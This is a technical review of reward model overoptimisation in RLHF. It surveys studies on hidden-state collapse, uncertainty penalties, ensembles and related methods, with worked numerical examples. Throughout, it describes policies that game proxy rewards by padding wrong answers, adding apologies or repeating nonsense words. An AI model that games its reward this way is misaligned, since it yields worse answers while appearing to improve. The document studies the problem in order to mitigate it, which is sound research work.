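reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces it. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 5 with a gold reward of 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 10. These values are only illustrative, since reaching d = 5 would require choosing from about 200 billion responses. The reinforcement learning curve bends more gently, and with α = 1 and β = 0.5 it peaks at d = 2.72 with a gold reward of 1.36. With β = 0.1 it would peak at about d = 8,100, so the same β has a different effect in each formula.

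Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models and more training pairs both led to higher gold rewards. Training a proxy for four passes over the same data instead of one did not change the gold reward, while one pass over four times as much data improved it substantially. Longer training should bring a reward model closer to collapse, so this result doesn't suggest that collapse made overoptimisation worse. But four passes may be too few to show an effect, and Gao and colleagues did not measure hidden states.

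Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold reward by itself. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy reward then selects partly for noise, and Gao and colleagues show that

expected gold gain = proxy gain · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the gold reward, a proxy gain of 10 brings a gold gain of 8. The gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls. It can fall only if there is a different kind of error, such as one that grows as responses become less like the training data.

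Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping, because the gold reward levelled off sooner but was no higher at a given KL divergence. They warned that this could depend on their training settings. In later experiments for InfoRM, Miao and colleagues found that a small KL penalty helped a standard proxy reward model, which is compatible with the penalty acting like early stopping.

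Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and training data. If that were generally true, hidden states would matter only through their effect on the loss. However, Razin, Wang and colleagues found in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that ranking accuracy, which is related to validation loss, doesn't determine how well a reward model trains a policy.

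### From merged features to a misleading score

The proposed explanation has four steps:

1. Two features agree in the training pairs, and training merges them in the hidden state.
2. Optimisation leads the policy to responses in which the features disagree.
3. These responses have the same hidden states as good ones, so the reward model can't tell them apart.
4. The reward keeps rising while quality stalls or falls.

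Suppose the two features are correctness and length. Correctness is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Length is −1 for a short answer, 1 for a long one, and higher for even longer ones. In every training pair, the chosen response is correct and long, and the rejected one is wrong and short. People care only about correctness. If the hidden state encodes only the sum of the two features, and the reward equals that sum, the rewards are as follows.

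| Response | Correctness | Length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen in training | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rejected in training | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Correct and very long | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong and heavily padded | −1 | 5 | 4 |

If a problem is too hard for the policy to solve, padding a wrong answer still raises its reward from −2 to 4, above the reward of the chosen training responses, but quality stays the same. If padding also introduces errors into answers that used to be right, quality falls as the reward rises.

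Reward models pick up such cues in practice. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy produced more and more apologies until training broke down. This case illustrates the second and fourth steps, but doesn't show that the reward model's hidden states had merged apologies with good answers.

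### A varied hidden state can give the same reward

Now suppose the hidden state keeps correctness and length as separate entries. The two responses in every training pair differ by (2, 2). If the reward head starts at zero and the hidden states stay fixed, every update changes both weights equally, so the reward is again proportional to the sum of the two entries. The padded wrong answer gets the same score as the very long correct one, although their hidden states are far apart.

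This holds for any linear reward head. Components perpendicular to w don't affect the reward, so removing them from a finished reward model would leave every policy trained on it unchanged. Variety in the representation therefore can't by itself prevent overoptimisation of a fixed reward. It can still affect overoptimisation through what the reward model learns about new responses, estimates of how reliable a reward is, and later retraining.

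To learn about new responses, the model needs training pairs in which the features disagree. Suppose that in 10% of training pairs, people prefer a short correct answer to a long wrong one. In the merged representation, both responses have a sum of zero, so the model can only guess between them and ranks 95% of all pairs correctly on average. With separate features, it can rank every pair correctly by giving length no weight.

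Even then, separate features don't help immediately. The first update on these data gives length 0.8 times the weight of correctness. With a weight of 1 for correctness and 0.8 for length, the padded wrong answer scores 3 and the long correct answer from training scores 1.8. The correct answer scores higher only once the weight of length falls below half that of correctness, so ending training too soon can leave the reward open to exploitation.

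Training on the disagreeing pairs also counteracts the merger itself. While the two responses in such a pair share a hidden state, the pair's loss stays at 0.69 and the gradient pushes the responses apart. Features are most likely to merge when no training pair separates them, but then nothing in training would lead the reward head to score them differently even if the representation kept them distinct. This considerably weakens the proposed explanation in the case of a policy trained once against a fixed reward.

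Hong and colleagues tracked a policy's gold reward but didn't report the effective ranks of the reward models used to train it, so their policy experiments don't settle the question.

### Estimating uncertainty from the last layer

A developer can also use the hidden state to judge whether a reward is reliable. The usual method trains several reward models and measures how much they disagree, which takes more memory and computation. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, need only one reward model. For a response with hidden state h, their estimate is

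U = b · √(hᵀM⁻¹h), with M = λI + the sum of hhᵀ over all training responses

The matrix M records how much of the training data lies in each direction. A hidden state has higher uncertainty when its direction was rarer in training. The constant b sets the scale, and λ keeps the matrix invertible.

In the example, suppose there are 50 training pairs in which correctness and length always agree, and both b and λ are 1.

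| Response | Reward | Uncertainty, separate features | Uncertainty, merged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and long | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Correct and very long | 4 | 1.43 | 0.20 |
| Wrong and heavily padded | 4 | 4.25 | 0.20 |

When the features are separate, subtracting the uncertainty from the reward gives the padded answer a score of −0.25, well below the ordinary correct answer's 1.90. When the features are merged, the padded answer still scores 3.80. It has the same hidden state as the very long correct answer, so no formula that uses only the hidden state can give the two answers different uncertainties. Variety in directions that the reward ignores can therefore protect a policy from overoptimisation, as long as training uses the uncertainty estimate.

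Zhang and colleagues justify the formula with a theorem about an infinitely wide network whose neural tangent kernel, a measure of how similarly two inputs respond to training, is positive definite. They also argue that hidden states from pretraining are general, while the reward head depends closely on the preference data. In the standard infinite-width limit, training barely changes a network's features, so the theorem's assumptions largely exclude the kind of merger that would make the estimate fail.

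The estimate can also miss gaps in the training data without collapse, because M is built from the hidden states of individual responses, while the reward head learns only from differences within pairs. Suppose the two responses in each pair are always equally long, but length varies between prompts. Length then counts as a well-covered direction in M, although no pair contains any information about how length should affect the reward. A matrix built from the differences h⁺ − h⁻ would show that this information is missing.

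Zhang and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimate with a gold model based on LLaMA-13B and a proxy and policy based on LLaMA-7B. They used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and TL;DR, a dataset of forum posts with summaries. On both datasets, the estimated uncertainty rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward. This suggests that the proxies' hidden states were still varied enough for the estimate to flag many unfamiliar responses. InfoRM's outlier detector also flags such responses, but in a compressed space.

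Their training method, AdvPO, applies the estimate to the policy as a whole. It trains the policy against the least favourable reward head still compatible with the data, which amounts to subtracting b√(gᵀM⁻¹g) from the average reward. Here g is the difference between the average hidden state of the policy's responses and that of a set of reference responses. In the gold-model experiments, the gold reward fell late in training with ordinary PPO but stayed high with AdvPO.

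With reward models trained on human preferences, AdvPO won 75% of comparisons with PPO on TL;DR and lost 18%. Part of this advantage came from AdvPO's use of reference responses, since it won 55% and lost 39% against a version of PPO that also used them. The corresponding figures for dialogue were 35.5% and 25%, with many ties. Both GPT-4 and human raters judged the comparisons, because GPT-4 alone favoured responses based on their position.

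### The policy's hidden states during overoptimisation

Huang and colleagues looked for signs of overoptimisation inside the policy. For each of 100 prompts from the UltraFeedback test set, they sorted by hand eight overoptimised and eight normal responses generated during reinforcement learning. They ran the responses through LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, averaged the last-layer hidden states over the tokens of each response and measured cosine similarity.

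| Responses compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Two overoptimised | 0.67 |
| Two normal | 0.75 |
| One of each | 0.45 |

These averages put the mean directions of the two groups roughly 50° apart. The overoptimised responses are also less similar to each other than the normal ones are, so they aren't all at a single point. The two groups are clearly separate in the policy's hidden states, but people could also tell them apart by reading the responses, and repeated words or formatting could produce much of the difference.

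The comparison uses averages of the policy's hidden states, not the reward model's last-token vectors, so it doesn't test whether the reward model represents overoptimised responses similarly to good ones. Running the same 1,600 responses through the reward model and comparing its last-token vectors would test this more directly.

Huang and colleagues built a method called R2M on this finding. It adds an attention layer that combines the policy's hidden states for all the tokens of a response with the reward model's last-token vector. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses to each prompt as a new preference pair, then trains only the reward model's attention layer and head on these pairs.

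On AlpacaEval 2, a LLaMA3-8B policy trained with the standard RLOO algorithm reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.4%. Retraining only the reward head raised it to 31.0%, and R2M, which uses the policy's hidden states, raised it to 34.5%. Replacing those states with random noise lowered it to 25.4%, so the gain depended on information in them. That information may not have to come from the policy, because R2M also gives the reward head access to every token. Testing a version that attends to the reward model's own token vectors instead would show whether the policy's states are needed.

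The new preference pairs also come from the reward model's own scores, with no new human labels. If an apologetic response wrongly gets the highest score, it becomes the chosen response in the next pair, and training reinforces the mistake. The win rates show that R2M produced better policies, but they don't track a gold reward during training, so they are only indirect evidence about overoptimisation.

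### Retraining on the policy's own responses

Some developers retrain the reward model on new labels for the policy's responses, which can correct errors that don't show up in the original data. Merged features limit this correction if only the reward head is retrained. Suppose raters prefer the very long correct answer to the padded wrong one. With separate features, their hidden states differ by (2, −2), so retraining raises the weight on correctness and lowers the weight on length. Training on equal numbers of these pairs and the original ones would bring the weight on length to zero. With merged features, the difference is zero, so the new pairs give the reward head no gradient. Training the whole network could still separate the two responses.

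Retraining the reward model can also fail because the policy determines which responses raters see. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) uses "alignment collapse" for a feedback loop in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting responses reinforces those errors. The term describes how the policy and reward model behave together, not the variety of hidden states.

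Their analysis treats the policy as moving first and the reward model as adapting to the data that the policy generates. A policy that accounted for this adaptation would maximise the current reward plus a steering term, which measures how each response would change future rewards. Standard training omits the steering term. With a squared-error loss and a linear reward head on frozen hidden states, their formula becomes

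steering term = −(r − u) · h̄ᵀH⁻¹h

where r is the learned reward, u is the true quality and h̄ is the average hidden state of the policy's responses. H is the average of hhᵀ over those responses plus a regularisation term, so it has the same form as M in the uncertainty estimate. When the response's hidden state points broadly the same way as the average, the term lowers the value of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones.

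In practice u is unknown, so Gauthier and colleagues also estimate the error from changes between successive versions of the reward model. If the network is frozen, the resulting correction depends only on hidden states and the reward head. Two responses with the same hidden state therefore get the same correction, even if one is right and the other wrong.

They first tested the correction in a ten-dimensional space where true quality has a single sharp peak and a small neural network learns the reward. Standard training moved towards the peak and then drifted away, while training with the correction reached it. Drift was especially likely when the reward network was too small to represent the true quality, and a larger network could improve standard training substantially. This supports the idea that a reward model does harm when it can't express a distinction, although the cause here was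 limited capacity, not pairwise training.

Their language model experiment used a Llama-3.2-1B policy and a reward model based on DeBERTa, a smaller text encoder. Another language model supplied the preferences. After 500 rounds, Qwen3.5-9B compared the policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

| Correction, compared with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
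|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Estimates the error from successive reward models | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The larger gain is hard to attribute to the steering term alone, because that version selects responses using the true preferences and standard training doesn't. The estimated correction is a fairer comparison, and its advantage shrinks to a 52.5% win rate if each tie counts as half a win.

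Only the reward head was trained in this experiment, so preference training couldn't have narrowed the hidden states. Any overoptimisation that the correction prevented must have had another cause. However, the comparison covers only the finished policies, so it doesn't show that quality fell during standard training.

### Too little variation in rewards

Narrow representations can also cause the opposite problem, in which the policy hardly changes. Razin and colleagues study reward variance, the variance of the reward across the policy's responses to the same prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

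(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. The result holds no matter how accurately the reward model ranks responses, because ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards. Rewards of 0.001 and 0 rank two responses the same way as rewards of 1 and 0, but give the policy a much weaker signal.

In their main experiment, ArmoRM supplied the true reward and Pythia-2.8B was the policy. They trained reward models on different mixtures of pairs from the policy and pairs from UltraFeedback. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking differences in the true reward while keeping its ranking of responses. They put all rewards on a common scale.

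| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate low-variance model improved the true reward more slowly than less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy worked better than training on the true reward. But with longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy.

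For a linear reward head with weights w, the variance in reward across a policy's responses to one prompt is wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance of the responses' hidden states. If the hidden states are all identical, the variance is zero and the policy has no reward differences to exploit. If they vary only along w, the variance can be high even though the representation is one-dimensional. A low effective rank therefore doesn't show whether a policy will train slowly or overoptimise.

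The two-point arrangement predicted by the penalised model can produce both problems, one after the other. If the points have rewards of 1 and −1 and each holds half of the responses, the reward variance is 1. Once 99% of the responses are at the higher point, the variance is about 0.04 and progress slows. By then the policy may already have learned to produce any bad responses that share the higher point.

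Huang and colleagues observed a related problem late in training, when the responses became more alike and their reward model gave them nearly identical scores. They added a loss term to increase the differences between scores. Removing this term lowered R2M's win rate from 34.5% to 32.3%. But the term standardises the rewards for each prompt before comparing them, so it doesn't change when every difference shrinks by the same factor. It mainly makes one response stand out from the rest rather than restoring reward variance.

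### Other causes and how to separate them

Reward can also rise while quality falls for several other reasons. Overoptimisation doesn't require noisy labels or biased annotators, since it occurred in the original gold-model experiment, where the labels had no random errors and the gold model defined quality. Label noise or annotator bias could still make the problem worse in real preference data.

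| Cause | How the reward goes wrong | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Mistaken labels distort the weights of features | Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation without it |
| Annotator bias | Raters favour something other than quality, such as length | The gold-model setup excludes it |
| Data coverage | No training pair separates the relevant features | More data helped in Gao and colleagues' experiments |
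| Limited capacity | The model can't represent the true preference | Larger models helped Gao and colleagues, and also Gauthier and colleagues in a small simulation |

Data coverage is the best-supported alternative to representation collapse as an explanation for overoptimisation. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's own responses tended to cause reward hacking. The models in the table above started from the same checkpoint but were trained on different pairs. Their hidden states may have differed too, but the difference in data is enough to explain why their rewards were less reliable on the policy's responses.

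An experiment on representation should therefore hold the data fixed. Researchers could label one set of pairs with a gold model and train two groups of reward models on it from the same checkpoint. In one group, a penalty would shrink the parts of the hidden states perpendicular to w. In the other, a penalty would keep those parts close to their values in the starting checkpoint. The penalties have to act during training, because shrinking those parts in a finished reward model leaves its rewards unchanged.

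The researchers would compare models with equal validation loss on the original kind of pairs and put their rewards on a common scale. They shouldn't match the models' accuracy on the policy's responses, because variety might help partly by improving generalisation to those responses. They would then use each reward model to train policies under three conditions, with several random seeds.

| Policy training | What a benefit from varied hidden states would look like |
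|---|---|
| Fixed reward alone | The gold reward peaks higher or later |
| Fixed reward minus last-layer uncertainty | Subtracting uncertainty helps the varied models more |
| Reward head retrained on new gold labels, with the rest frozen | Retraining corrects more of the varied models' errors |

Repeating this experiment with different shares of pairs in which correctness and length disagree would separate the effect of representation from that of coverage. If they never disagree, then by the argument above, both groups should have similar gold curves under the fixed reward and differ only under the other two conditions. Adding random label errors to some runs would show whether noise changes the result.

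The same experiment could test whether the reward model's hidden states fail to distinguish the responses. Once the gold reward starts to fall, researchers could take pairs of policy responses that the proxy ranks wrongly and train new reward heads on the proxy's frozen hidden states, as in the test proposed earlier for close pairs.

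## Which changes to training help?

Several changes to reward model training lead to better policies, but few studies check whether the hidden states also changed. The best evidence on overoptimisation comes from training the reward model to keep generating text and from combining several reward models. For a third method, which keeps the hidden states near their starting values, there are measurements of the hidden states but no reinforcement learning experiments.

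### Keeping the language-modelling head

Developers normally replace the language-modelling head, the output layer that predicts the next token, with a reward head that has random weights. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, argue that training through a random head distorts useful features from pretraining. With 8,000 preference pairs, their ordinary reward model scored 65.1% on HHH-Alignment, a benchmark of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while a model with frozen features and a newly trained head scored 68.8%. The two were level on another benchmark, MT-Bench, and with 40,000 pairs the ordinary model scored higher on both. Distortion therefore seems to matter mainly for small datasets.

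Their method, hidden-state regularisation, keeps both heads on the same hidden states and trains them together:

loss = (1 − α) · Bradley–Terry loss + α · text loss

text loss = −log σ(β log π(y⁺|x))

Here π(y⁺|x) is the probability that the language-modelling head gives the chosen response, α is 0.01 and β is 0.1. Because whole responses have very low probabilities, the text loss is almost exactly −β log π(y⁺|x), a tenth of the ordinary SFT loss. For example, a log-probability of −100 gives a text loss of 10.00005. This explains why the ordinary SFT loss worked about as well when Yang and colleagues set α to 0.001. They also tried two versions of the DPO loss, which did worse when there was little training data.

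Like the DPO loss, the text loss pushes hidden states in many directions. But the model predicts each token from the hidden state at the previous token, and no token follows the last one. If the reward head uses the hidden state at the last token, the text loss can help keep that state from collapsing only through the shared weights.

The table gives accuracies for gemma-2b-it. "Familiar data" means held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback, the training dataset.

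| Training | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 pairs, plain loss | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 pairs, three-model ensemble | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000 pairs, text loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 pairs, plain loss | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 pairs, three-model ensemble | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 40,000 pairs, text loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

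The text-loss models in this table also have a larger, nonlinear reward head. The head can't explain the whole gain, because setting α to zero lowered the scores on the two benchmarks. On RewardBench, Yang and colleagues also tested a version with an ordinary linear head. With Mistral-7B and 40,000 pairs, it averaged 78.3%, compared with 68.2% for the plain loss. Much of that difference came from the reasoning category, where the score rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. Label smoothing, a small change to the target probabilities, reached 79.7% in that category, so reasoning scores on this dataset may vary a lot between training runs.

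When the text loss used general text from web pages, papers and books instead of the chosen responses, the model trained on 40,000 pairs scored 74.5% on HHH-Alignment. This was half the gain over the plain model that the text loss gave with chosen responses. Preserving general language ability seems to account for part of the benefit, and learning to imitate preferred responses may account for the rest.

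A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled 20,000 pairs for the policy experiments. In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 responses, the gold score rose by about 1.5 with a Mistral-7B reward model trained with the text loss and by 0.5 with a plain one. In the PPO runs, which had no KL penalty, gold scores under the plain reward models began to fall early while proxy scores kept rising. Under the text-loss models, both scores rose. The advantage persisted when the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels. GPT-4o also compared the final policies on 100 prompts and chose the text-loss policy in 68% of cases with the Gemma reward models and 73% with Mistral.

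This is direct evidence of less overoptimisation. But Yang and colleagues did not report any measure of hidden-state variety, so it isn't clear whether the text loss works by preventing collapse.

### Staying close to the starting model

Representation Anchoring penalises changes to the hidden states directly. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, developed it for weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. The set-up is a stand-in for people supervising systems whose work they can't fully judge. If the weak model gives response A a probability q of being better than B, and the strong model gives it p, the loss is

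−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) + λ · (D(A) + D(B))

D is the squared difference between the strong model's final-layer hidden states and those of a frozen copy of it made before training, averaged over the response's tokens and the entries of each vector.

The strong models had 8 billion parameters, and the weak models had 1 billion in the Llama experiments and 1.7 billion in the Qwen experiments. Le and colleagues trained on one of three helpfulness or three harmlessness datasets, then tested on the other two of the same kind. The table shows the two largest gains and the two largest losses from anchoring among the 24 transfers.

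| Model, training data → test data | Weak model | Strong model, plain | Strong model, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | 53.0% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 → UltraFeedback | 67.4% | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| Llama, Anthropic Helpful → HelpSteer3 | 64.3% | 68.9% | 66.3% |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 → Anthropic Helpful | 59.4% | 59.4% | 56.8% |

Anchoring improved 17 of the 24 transfers, and the average gain across all 24 was 0.9 percentage points. Le and colleagues chose λ using the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, which also had some of the largest gains. Without that model's two transfers, the average gain is about 0.6 points. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training datasets rose by 1.1 points on average, so the transfer gains did not come at the expense of accuracy on familiar data.

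Anchoring removed most of the damage from weak labels, but most of the difficulty of moving between datasets remained. Strong models trained on the original labels of one dataset scored 5.2 points lower on a second dataset than models trained on that second one. Weak labels lowered scores by a further 1.15 points without anchoring and 0.23 points with it. Ordinary reward models don't have the weak-label problem, and the experiments did not include an anchored model trained on the original labels.

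Le and colleagues compared the hidden states of Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 with those of the starting model, using two measures of similarity between sets of vectors, centred kernel alignment and canonical correlation analysis. Anchored models were generally closer to the starting model than plain ones, and most of the change was in the middle and final layers. The strongest penalty kept the hidden states closest but gave lower accuracy. Neither measure counts how many dimensions the hidden states occupy, so the results don't show whether plain training had reduced that number.

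Anchoring also improved linear probes trained to predict the original HelpSteer3 preferences from the frozen hidden states. Their accuracy rose from 71.1% to 75.2% on HelpSteer3 and from 55.1% to 60.0% on Anthropic Helpful. But the plain model's own reward head was right on 75.7% of the HelpSteer3 pairs, and a linear probe on the same vectors could have matched it by learning the same weights. The plain model's probes must have used different vectors or not reached the best fit, so they may understate how much preference information the model kept.

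The penalty is also puzzlingly small. If every entry of every hidden state moved by 1, the penalty would add 0.0002 to a pair's loss at the chosen λ of 0.0001, while a model that scores both responses equally has a preference loss of 0.69. A term this small would normally have little effect. Typical entries may move much further than 1, or the code may scale the penalty differently. The chosen λ was the smallest that Le and colleagues tried, so an even weaker penalty might work better.

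Penalizing changes to the network's weights gave similar benefits. For Llama trained on HelpSteer3, the penalty's best setting achieved about three quarters of anchoring's average gain on the two other datasets. Keeping the model close to its starting state seems to help in this case, whether the constraint applies to weights or hidden states.

The only test of response selection was best-of-4 on UltraFeedback, where the model trained with anchoring picked the best response 2.2 percentage points more often than the model from plain weak-to-strong training. Choosing from four responses corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.64, which is too little optimisation to test for overoptimisation. Anchoring added about 14% to training time in one representative run.

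### Equal scores for reworded answers

A reward model should usually give two wordings of the same answer the same score. *reWordBench* tests this with 28 changes to RewardBench inputs, such as typos, extra quotation marks and paraphrases. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct response always puts the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the wrong one puts it under a heading. One of the 28 changes swaps these formats, and it cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

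The remedy in *reWordBench* trains on human scores, not pairs. Llama-3-70B-Instruct writes a paraphrase y′ of each response y, and the loss for a response with score s is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

with α set to 10. The second term deliberately merges inputs that the model could otherwise tell apart. If people don't care which wording they get, the distinction carries no information about preferences, so the merger costs nothing and leaves the policy fewer ways to raise its reward through wording alone. The hidden states can still differ, because the loss only requires their components along w to match.

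Suppose ordinary training would give some feature of the wording a weight c, and paraphrasing replaces that feature with an independent random value. The consistency term then reduces the best weight to c/(1 + 2α), which is c/21 at α = 10. Adding the paraphrases to the training data with the same scores would reduce it only to c/2. A feature that paraphrasing leaves unchanged keeps its full weight, so the method does little to reduce a preference for long answers if Llama's paraphrases are about as long as the originals. The method can also remove real differences in quality, as in poems, where the wording matters.

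| RewardBench category | Original inputs, standard → consistent | Changed inputs, standard → consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% |

Consistency training lowered accuracy on the original inputs in every category and raised it on the changed inputs in every category except safety. The training data contained no explicit safety examples, which may explain the exception. Much of the improvement was on changes the model had never seen in training. For hard chat and reasoning, paraphrasing itself still reduced accuracy by about as much as it had before consistency training.

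Llama-3-70B-Instruct, used as the judge, preferred the consistent reward model's best-of-64 choices to the standard model's. It also preferred responses from policies fine-tuned on such choices, and the highest win rate was 59%. The judge had also written the paraphrases, so any bias it has towards certain wording may have affected both the training and the test. These comparisons don't measure gold reward as optimisation increases, so they are evidence of better responses but don't establish whether overoptimisation fell.

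### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble leaves the loss unchanged and trains several reward models, then lowers the reward when they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five models on the same data and compared three ways to combine their scores:

- the mean
- the minimum
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

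Suppose four reward models give a response a reward of 2 and a fifth gives it 7, while all five give another response 2.8. Taking the mean ranks the first response higher, 3 to 2.8. Taking the minimum ranks it lower, 2 to 2.8, and so does subtracting half the variance from the mean, 1 to 2.8. A policy can exploit the mean by finding a response that one model greatly overrates, but to exploit the minimum it has to find one that every model overrates.

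Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and reward models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. In most runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. The main best-of-n results used ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models and up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Compared with the average single model, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but the two conservative rules for combining them did not.

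Under PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. With a single reward model, this required a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. Four models gave most of the benefit, and the ensembles also helped when the reward models were larger or had more training data.

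The members of these ensembles share a pretrained backbone and training data, and differ only in the initial weights of the reward head and the order of the data. They could therefore share blind spots. In the earlier example with correctness and length, if every member merges the two features, all of them overrate the padded wrong answer, and the error can't be detected from their disagreement.

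Keeping the features separate may not help either. In that version of the example, training changes both weights equally, so the difference between them stays at its random initial value. For a 4,096-entry hidden state, the initial weights commonly have a standard deviation of about 1/64. If all the members reach the same margin on the training pairs, their rewards for the padded answer then vary by only about 0.07 around an average of 4, which is too little for either conservative rule to lower the reward noticeably. Members with different backbones or training data would be more likely to disagree.

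In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained using PPO without a KL penalty exploited the minimum score of a three-model ensemble and filled its answers with repeated nonsense words. This fits the finding that ensembles need some KL penalty under PPO, although it doesn't show whether a shared backbone was the cause. Ensembles also take a lot of compute. Training one 7-billion-parameter reward model on 40,000 pairs took Yang and colleagues about 94 GPU hours, so three would take about 281, and every member has to score each response during policy training.

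### A limit on confidence

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes variational in-context reward modelling (ICRM), which limits the growth of reward margins. The reward model receives example preference pairs in its input before it scores a new pair, so a developer can change the preferences it applies without retraining it.

For each response, the model outputs a utility, which plays the part of the reward, and a confidence score. Together these define a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability z between 0 and 1. Here z is the probability that a person prefers the chosen response, and the mean of the distribution is the usual σ(margin). The loss is

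−(average of log z) + (λ/N) · KL(Beta distribution ‖ uniform distribution)

The KL term penalises a belief that moves far from treating every value of z as equally likely. It matters less as the number of examples grows. Hong, Tang and Wang prove that if the outputs are free to take any value, the loss has a single best solution:

preferred probability = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

The predicted preference matches the belief of a person who starts with no opinion and then sees the chosen response win N/λ times. With λ = 1, it is 67% after one example and 94% after 16. The corresponding margins are log 2 ≈ 0.69 and log 17 ≈ 2.83, so the predicted preference stays away from 0 and 1.

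Hong, Tang and Wang conclude that this prevents reward overoptimisation, but the theorem concerns confidence on the training pairs. In the correctness and length example, limiting the margin would shrink every reward by the same factor. The padded wrong answer would still score higher than an ordinary correct one, and best-of-n sampling would choose the same response. The best margin is also the same for every pair with the same number of examples, however strongly people prefer one response to the other. Limiting the margin therefore stops rewards from growing without limit, but it doesn't remove the uniform margins predicted by the penalised free-vector model.

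A finite target margin does not seem to be enough by itself to keep the gold score from falling. Standard label smoothing of 10% sets a target probability of 90%, the same as the ICRM optimum for eight examples with λ = 1. When Yang and colleagues used 10% smoothing with Mistral-7B reward models, the gold score fell rapidly in both best-of-n sampling and PPO. This is only a partial test of ICRM, which differs from label smoothing in other ways.

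The ICRM experiments used Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B and mostly tested how well the model adapts. Accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5% to 70.8% as the number of examples increased, and on moral dilemmas the predicted preferences were better calibrated than those of a language model acting as judge. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a policy trained with ICRM rewards beat one trained with an exact answer checker by more than 2.5 percentage points in accuracy, but this doesn't show what happened to the hidden states. Developers also have to choose the examples, which make every input longer, and accuracy is low when there are few.

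### How the methods compare

The last four rows of the table cover methods from earlier sections.

| Method | What it changes | Evidence on representations | Evidence on overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state regularisation | Adds a text-generation loss | None | Gold reward kept rising in best-of-n and PPO |
| Representation Anchoring | Penalises distance from the starting hidden states | Closer to the starting model, with more accurate probes | Best-of-4 only |
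| Paraphrase consistency | Penalises different scores for rewordings | None | Better responses from best-of-64, but no gold-reward curve |
| Ensembles | Combines several reward models | None | Conservative rules prevented it in best-of-n, and in PPO with a small KL penalty |
| ICRM | Adds example pairs and a limit on confidence | None | Proof covers only confidence on training pairs |
| BSR | Penalises a non-zero average reward | Less variation in length; the comparison of ranks is confounded | Gold reward kept rising in one experiment |
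| NormBT | Reweights pairs by representation distance | None after training | Better choices in best-of-n |
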